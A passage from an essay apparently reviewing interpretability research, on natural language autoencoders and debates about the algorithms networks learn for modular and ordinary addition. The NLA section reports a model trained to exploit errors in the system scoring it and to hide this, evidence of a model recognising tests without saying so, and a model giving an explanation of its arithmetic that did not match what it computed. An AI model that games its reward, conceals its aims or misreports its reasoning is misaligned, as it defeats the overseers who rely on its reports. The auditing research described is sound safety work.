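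Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector, the list of numbers at one point in the text, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The score is

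1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

so guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became nonsense while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalised the verbaliser for departing from their style. The explanations are fluent because of these measures.

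The NLA's explanations have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared, so the researchers suspected the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

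Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The auditors were AI agents, so the game doesn't measure how much NLAs help people. When an agent could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the scoring errors, searching worked well and using the NLA as well didn't improve the results.

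### Identifying without explaining

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations contain false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. One explanation of a rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A reader can catch such an error by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a statement about the model's reasoning. The researchers also say that they can't trace a statement to a particular part of the activation, and that the verbaliser could describe something that isn't in the activation. They recommend trusting recurring themes over single details, and confirming anything important by another method.

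In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the score itself. In their example, a two-part explanation says that a state becomes active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is using it to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the mention of those words alone, so the second part could be missing or false without lowering the score.

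In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, one at a time, to false alternatives and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But the reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the explanations and collapsed when Dingeto masked their content words, so the score seems to depend on the gist. This supports Anthropic's advice to read for themes, and it suggests that a good score is weak evidence for any particular sentence.

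Some claims have better evidence. In the rabbit example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with a rhyme that suited the mouse. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and applied the difference, odd answers became much more common.

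Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but deny that this makes the explanation's description of them correct. The same edit could have shifted a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions, or just a tendency towards even numbers. They make a similar point about NLA evidence that Claude recognises tests without saying so. That evidence rises and falls as expected when researchers make a test more or less realistic, but a state that only tracked how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way.

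Their most serious objection is that researchers may not be able to follow the advice to confirm findings independently. Researchers can look at the training data when a model answers in Russian, but there may be nothing independent to check when a model hides its aims, and detecting hidden aims is the main reason to want such a tool.

### Can one metric serve two purposes?

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, uses NLAs to criticise the whole pragmatic programme. Interpretability research can be judged by whether it improves understanding or by whether it improves some measured outcome. Yogesh argues that work that has to do both takes the extra effort of studying internals, then competes with easier methods that skip this step. Researchers keep whatever improves the metric and stop asking whether they have learned anything. On this view, NLAs may fail by both standards,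 because nobody can trace their explanations to the activation and an overseer may act on reasoning that never took place.

The pragmatists had answers to most of this before NLAs appeared. The DeepMind team points out that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers must find a hidden goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The Gemini case was a task of this kind. The team also distrusts reconstruction scores as much as Šekrst and Geld do, having spent months improving them for sparse autoencoders. A consistent pragmatist would judge an NLA by its auditing results and ignore its reconstruction score of 0.7. As for the risk of error, the team no longer believes that tracing internal parts is inherently more rigorous than reading a model's written reasoning. Either can mislead, so researchers should try to refute their conclusions and combine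 several kinds of evidence.

This is a good reply about the score, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden aims. Researchers know the answer to an auditing game only because they planted it, and success there may not carry over to a motive that nobody planted. The team calls such games far from perfect proxies, and warns more generally that people who optimise too hard for a proxy will end up fitting its quirks. Its example is a lie detector that responds only to open admissions of lying, which could score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

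The team's favourite example gives some support to the worry that metrics get in the way of understanding. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Making the model misbehave more often would have been a terrible target to optimise. Jack Lindsey, who led that work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help along the way. A reader of the DeepMind post went further and argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

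The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They let researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm what they have found. They also think the field already has plenty of curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it.

Šekrst and Geld propose a check that should appeal to both camps. A researcher edits the part of an NLA explanation that describes what a state does, then sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim, and the researcher should mark the claim as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher can use the difference between the two versions to steer the model, as in the rabbit example, and check whether it behaves as expected if the claim is true.

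## Is there one clean algorithm to find? Evidence from modular addition

The Clock is a short, general procedure for modular addition that Nanda and colleagues recovered in 2023 from the weights of a trained network. That same year, Zhong and colleagues found networks that use a different method, which they named the Pizza. Researchers have since argued about whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one. If training always leads to the same algorithm, researchers need to find it only once, but if small changes in training can produce a new one, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next.

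### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some networks the attention part worked normally. In others they fixed it so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both kinds of network could place the numbers on circles, as the Clock does, but the Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two points. Fixed attention can't multiply them. It can only average them, which gives the point midway between a and b:

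midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets is a direction, half of the combined angle. The part in front stretches or shrinks it, and may flip it to the opposite side of the circle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line consists of two opposite slices, which explains the name. The network still has to double the angle, so that opposite slices lead to the same answer. Neurons that replace negative values with zero can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for candidate c is then roughly

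|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both equal 2. The Clock gives the two pairs identical scores, but the Pizza multiplies those scores by different factors.

| Pair | Factor at k = 1 | Factor at k = 2 | Factor at k = 3 | Total score of the right answer |
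|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.75 |

At k = 1, the right answer scores 0.34 higher than its neighbours for 5 + 4, but only 0.08 higher for 3 + 6. The numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on that circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices are narrow. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre itself and gives no information about their sum. For 3 + 6, the other two frequencies make up for the small margin at k = 1, and no wrong answer scores more than 0.22 in total for either pair.

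Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the methods apart. One test, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the score responds to tiny changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses should be the same. In the Clock they generally differ, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other. The similarity was 99.4 percent in a network with fixed attention and 33.4 percent in one with normal attention.

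Another test, distance irrelevance, divides the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b by the score's spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other network.

The researchers also cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza's formula then explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock's. This network got 32.8 percent of pairs right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The network with normal attention got every pair right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b.

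When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to normal, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. Some networks may have used the Pizza at some frequencies and the Clock at others.

The comparison leaves out most of the trained networks. Only 34 percent of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks had embeddings that passed the test for clean circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. A network that mixed several frequencies in one direction would fail this test, so the networks that failed may still have used waves throughout. The study left their methods for later work.

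### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

In May 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposed a template that covers both methods. The template comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a sum with a large modulus into independent sums with smaller ones.

Suppose we want 8 + 9 modulo 15. Since 15 is 3 × 5, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. Modulo 3, the numbers are 2 and 0, so the answer has remainder 2 and must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Modulo 5, the numbers are 3 and 4, which make 7, so the answer again has remainder 2 and must be 2, 7 or 12. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the lists share exactly one number, provided that the smaller moduli have no common factor. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

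A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors, so the theorem can't split it. The paper therefore replaces cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a neuron treats almost alike. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, adding 6 to a number moves it 11 × 6/66 = 1 turn around the circle, so 0, 6, 12 and so on land on the same spot and form a true coset. With modulus 67, adding 6 moves a number 66/67 of a turn, so 0, 6 and 12 land next to each other and form an approximate coset. A wave that equals 1 at 0 equals 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12.

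The proposed algorithm picks a few frequencies. At each one, some neurons respond when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset. A wrong candidate may share a coset with the answer at one frequency but is unlikely to at all of them, so adding up the evidence across frequencies singles out the right answer. The researchers prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare this template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue.

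The researchers tested the idea on transformers and plain multilayer networks with one to four layers. In nearly all of them, including the designs associated with the Clock and the Pizza, the input to each first-layer neuron was close to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b at the same frequency. Across many training settings, the researchers could replace the neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. With modulus 66, networks also favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

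This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because the definition of an approximate coset is broad. A wave is positive on about half the circle, so an approximate coset modulo 67 can contain 33 numbers. The proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets assumes only that they compute waves, and the researchers acknowledge that any such wave would qualify. Any method built from waves therefore fits that part of the template. The logarithmic count and the preference for exact cosets are more informative, since they could have turned out otherwise.

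The paper also calls the Clock and the Pizza very different circuits, so it doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues at the circuit level. Its claim is about a more abstract description.

### Discs and a torus

In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that even the circuits are the same. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and recorded the inputs to all the first-layer neurons of one frequency. Each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

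In both networks, two dimensions contained more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints would. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would be in the same place, and the points would form a circle.

Whether the points form a disc or a torus depends on the two waves that each neuron adds, one in a and one in b. If both waves peak at the same number, the neurons together can represent only the sum of the two vectors, and the points form a disc. If the peaks are unrelated, the neurons represent both positions separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes up four dimensions here. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that join the two vectors end to end instead of adding them. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that this design behaved very differently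 from the others.

To see whether the published networks were typical, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers made each neuron most active. They compared the resulting distributions using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was about 0.03 between the designs with fixed and normal attention, and between 0.17 and 0.29 from the end-to-end design to the other three. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

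The disc alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because variation of less than 1 percent of the total could still affect the output. The researchers also report that some neurons in networks with normal attention contain a wave in the sum a + b, which the Clock requires. They describe attention as a weak source of such terms.

Their results on the older tests also complicate their argument. They computed gradient symmetricity for every combination of two inputs and a candidate answer. The designs with fixed and normal attention were 0.78 apart on this measure and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. Neither measure could classify every network correctly. On gradient symmetricity, both designs were also far from a plain network that adds the two input vectors, although all three form discs. The tests probably disagree because they cover different parts of the network. The disc describes what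 enters the first layer of neurons, whereas the gradient reflects everything between the embeddings and the score.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus as part of the same family, because adding its coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. But flattening loses information. Two nearly opposite numbers end up near the centre of the disc whatever their sum, while different pairs stay well apart on the torus. Networks with a torus could go directly to a circle in the next layer, but some of the others still had a disc there. Whether the torus and the disc count as one algorithm depends on whether this loss of information matters.

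There is less dispute about the circle itself. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) ask why networks adding modulo 97 learn a circle, which takes two dimensions, when an influential theory of classifiers predicts 96. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that the higher-dimensional arrangement lowers the loss by an amount that stays bounded however many answers there are, while the circle reduces the penalty for large weights by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. Many networks would therefore tend to learn a circle, however they then combine a and b.

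### One algorithm in 154 neurons or 254

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of one algorithm with two implementations. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 31 and used the first layer's outgoing weights to measure how many of its 256 neurons were effectively in use. The figure was about 154 with a standard training method and 254 when they rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron. In layers with 2,048 neurons, it rose from 332 to 2,046.

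Both versions passed the researchers' checks for the same wave-based computation, and a formula fitted to the scores was enough to classify every unseen pair. Test accuracy was 99.8 percent with the standard method and 97.6 percent with the equalised one. Networks that spread the computation widely tolerated the deletion of neurons better, while those that concentrated it learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been mostly idle. A difference in implementation can therefore matter to an engineer even when nobody disputes the algorithm.

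### Combining shuffles

A parallel dispute concerns networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five objects when one shuffle is followed by another. For shuffles, the network receives two and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both, where the order matters, unlike in addition.

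Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use a generalised version of the Clock. A matrix, or square table of numbers, can represent each shuffle, so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two input shuffles, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes candidate c. The score for c is the sum of the numbers on the final matrix's diagonal. It is largest when c is the combination of the two shuffles, because undoing c then cancels them exactly. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

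In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the scores predicted from two sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the actual scores. Erasing the products of the larger matrices from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The researchers found the same method in networks trained on seven groups. However, networks with different random seeds used different sets of matrices, so the researchers concluded that networks learn different circuits from the same family.

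Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that records whether a shuffle is even or odd. Their account instead uses cosets, which here are sets of shuffles with something in common, such as all those that move the first object to fifth place.

Suppose a neuron detects that set. The first shuffle moves the first object to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to fifth place. The object ends up fifth only if m and n are the same. The neuron adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on m, and subtracts the corresponding value for n. The total is zero exactly when the object ends up fifth. Any positive total makes the neuron active, which is evidence against the whole set. Other neurons, with the signs reversed, become active for negative totals. Twenty-five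 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons did no harm, as expected if the neurons depend on cancellation, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Making the neurons active for negative totals too lowered the loss further, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They also showed that counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with those from matrices, which could explain why the evidence had seemed to favour multiplication.

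Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both accounts had missed. For shuffles of four objects, it can be pictured as a tetrahedron with one object at each corner. The matrix for a shuffle moves the tetrahedron so that every corner lands on a corner. For five objects, the corners are replaced by five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Many shuffles move a given point to the same place, so the neuron's input takes the same value on a whole coset, which fits the coset account. The structure also fits the matrix account, because matrices move the points. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single input to a single neuron, having both of the earlier properties is equivalent to having the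 new one. The earlier studies had each described the neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together.

The new account also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the more common set and 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by converting them into proofs of minimum accuracy, the method that Gross and colleagues had used on the networks that find the largest number. They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed 50.4 percent on average, with results close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for about half. Computing the new account's guarantee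 took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The matrix account alone also gave no useful guarantee, because it leaves out how the neurons do the multiplication.

A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account because, as Wu and colleagues point out, they may have made unnecessarily harsh assumptions when they turned the account into a proof. But they also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account can't describe and got results in the same direction, so passing those tests was weak support for the account.

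Of the 100 networks, 45 did not fit the new account. In some, different neurons used inconsistent directions, and these networks had a higher loss. In others, certain pairs of points were missing. So no known clean algorithm covers all the networks, even with one task and one design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites the coset circuits as a reason to expect approximate cosets in networks trained on any group. The failed proofs suggest that approximate cosets would be only part of an explanation.

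### When are two algorithms the same?

Computer scientists have no agreed rule for when two programs count as the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one, every program is its own algorithm, so changing one line creates a new one. At the other, all programs that compute the same function are one algorithm, so merge sort and quicksort are the same. The paper seeks a definition between these extremes and treats the choice of where to draw the line as subjective.

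*When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) shares this doubt and discusses Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. With 48 and 18, we can keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which gives 30, 12, 6 and 6. We can also divide and keep the remainders, which gives 12, 6 and 0. Both methods find 6, and people call both Euclidean, though division takes fewer steps. A different paper, *When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025), proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes.

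The Clock and the Pizza are like the two versions of Euclid's method. Both place numbers on circles, combine them, and compare the result with every candidate at several frequencies. The evidence of shared waves supports calling them one algorithm at that level. At a more detailed level they differ, because the Clock multiplies coordinates while the Pizza averages them and doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues are justified in saying that a network's design affects how it combines the numbers, because their tests detect a difference that also appears when they remove circles. The similar discs don't overturn that result, but they make it doubtful that networks with normal attention run a pure Clock.

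Interventions could make the question more precise if each side said which intermediate value it expects. The combined value depends only on a + b in the Clock, while its size also depends on a − b in the Pizza. Suppose we run a network on 3 + 6 modulo 7, record the combined value at k = 1, and insert it into a run on 5 + 4. This should change nothing in a Clock, but in a Pizza it should lower the right answer's score at that frequency from 0.90 to 0.22. Researchers would have to repeat this at each layer, since a network might start with a disc and remove the dependence on a − b later. If networks with normal attention remove that dependence and those with fixed attention keep it all the way to the scores, they run different algorithms at this level of description. If both kinds treat it the same way throughout, they are better described as two implementations of one algorithm.

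The claim that networks share a common template needs to be tested between networks. Researchers could take the combined value from one network, translate it into a second network's activations at a matching frequency, and see whether the second network finishes the sum correctly. They would have to fit the translation on some pairs of numbers and test it on others. The translation would also have to be simple, such as a rotation and a change of scale, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit any network.

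## Does a mixture of heuristics count as competence? Evidence from addition in language models

Language models learn to add while learning to predict text. The method researchers find inside them differs from the one taught in schools, and it isn't a table of memorised sums either. Critics take this as a sign that the models can't really add. People who reject mechanistic chauvinism don't count unfamiliarity alone as a fault, and they judge the method by whether it works on new and larger numbers.

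### Thousands of small rules

The main evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without training them further on arithmetic. The problems, such as 226 − 68, used numbers small enough to fit in one token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes in a single step. The models therefore had to answer immediately, without written working. The researchers found and tested the circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly.

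They located the circuit by patching activations from one problem, such as 21 + 17, into a run on another, such as 226 − 68, and measuring how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, it kept 96 percent of the model's performance.

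Only about 200 neurons in each later layer mattered much, or 3,200 per operation across 16 layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one was active and found that 91 percent followed a pattern simple enough to name. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists the types. Some neurons respond when a number lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits, and others when the two numbers are equal. Another type, found in division, favours a small set of answers.

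One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, for example, is strongly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This helps with 226 − 68, but the neuron alone can't distinguish the answer, 158, from the other numbers in the range. Suppose that two more neurons favour answers ending in 8 and answers from 140 to 165, and that each neuron adds one point to the numbers it favours. Then 158 gets three points, and every other number gets at most two.

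| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer gets the highest total, although no single neuron identifies it. The real circuit adds up many more contributions, of different sizes. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even, and pass this information to later layers.

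Deleting all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems to which their rule applied. Other rules still contributed to the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. The drop was usually smaller on problems to which the rule didn't apply. Nikankin and colleagues then chose neurons to delete for each problem separately, from all the rules that applied to it. In Pythia, deleting 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They also found that Pythia built up its rules gradually, without a sudden change like grokking.

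They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Each rule covers many sums, unlike an entry in a table, but nothing guarantees that the rules together always produce the right answer. When Llama3-8B made a mistake, more of its heuristic neurons applied to the problem, on average, than when it was right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

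Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types of rule by looking for patterns they could recognise. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 might be an isolated trick or part of a more systematic method, and we can't tell which from its activation pattern alone.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add by a systematic method. They tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

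They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. The line gives the number's rough size, and the circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives its last digit.

In the proposed method, the model adds by applying the Clock to each circle. For 36 + 59, it starts at 6 on the circle of period 10, moves 9 steps and lands on 5. The circle of period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the circle of period 100 gives 95. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

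To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for the first number with the nearest match on the helix, which has only nine coordinates. At the best layer this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. So the model does use the helix, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and the trigonometry in the title is still a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

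### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59, and found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other looks only at the last digits and uses what is in effect a memorised rule that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

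When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced how it had computed 95, they found the same two paths as before. The explanation was readable and familiar, but it did not describe what had produced the answer. The model had learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and had learned its method of doing them separately in training.

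The last-digit path also works outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 became active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The path is more than a memorised answer to 36 + 59, since it also helps the model date journal articles.

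### Do the three accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is over what to call the same components. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 is a heuristic to Nikankin and colleagues, part of a circle to Kantamneni and Tegmark, and part of the last-digit path in the Anthropic study. The Anthropic study's rough estimate of the sum likewise resembles Nikankin and colleagues' range heuristic or a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's line.

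*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that these describe the same machinery at different levels. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total, that perform much of the addition. The neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and it writes its result to a circle with the same period. Deleting the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

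When the researchers deleted the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. Each cluster therefore behaves like a heuristic that narrows down the answer, as in the bag of heuristics, and all the clusters follow one scheme, as in the Clock algorithm.

Llama uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from 6 + 8 into the question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched activations from the month question into 6 + 8, it tended to answer 14. The model could have the right sum when it gave the wrong month. Patching recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of cases on questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October".

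The circle account still has gaps. The researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal to change the model's answer by moving its position on them. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Nikankin and colleagues also maintain that circles are only part of the mechanism. The deletion experiments don't settle whether they are right, because removing one frequency from a Clock should also weaken the right answer without eliminating it.

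Naganna and colleagues found that each of three Llama models uses a common core of heuristic neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in computer code and as word problems. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run repaired more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copied activations come from late layers and may simply contain the answer. But it shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in every format.

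### Numbers too long for one token

A fixed set of circles can't be the whole method for larger numbers. For example, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Feucht and colleagues found that patching in a sum of 14 also raised the probability of 114. An estimate of size can separate the two, but estimates get less useful as numbers grow. To tell apart two 20-digit numbers that differ by 100, the estimate would need to be accurate to 18 digits.

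Models handle long numbers in pieces and write the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so a model has to anticipate them. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 4 if the units produce a carry and 3 if they don't. The units add up to 12, so it is 4.

According to Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, language models look only one digit ahead when adding, which works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. Counting the uncertain carries suggests why. With two random numbers, looking at the next column leaves the carry uncertain 10 percent of the time, when that column's digits add up to 9. With three, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and it remains uncertain 20 percent of the time.

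Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something less like a rule and more like a measurement. They gave the model Qwen3-4B sums of three 10-digit numbers and concluded that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

carry estimate = next column's total / 10 + following column's total / 100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry before rounding is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. But the model's estimate is noisy, and a true value of 0.98 might come out as 1.02, which would make the carry 1 instead of 0. As this account predicts, errors were most common when the true value was close to a whole number. A simple classifier could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one.

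With perfect precision, this formula would work for numbers of any length, but in practice the noise limits it. For example, if the next five columns each add up to 9, the quantity is at least 0.99999, and whether it reaches 1 depends on digits further to the right.

Small networks trained only on addition can have a similar weakness. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a one-layer transformer for five-digit sums that failed on cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through four columns. Only about one random sum in 22,000 has a carry that runs the full length like this, so the fault would barely affect ordinary test scores, as with the consecutive numbers in the sorting study. Researchers have since trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers perfectly, so transformers can learn to handle these carries, at least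 at a fixed length.

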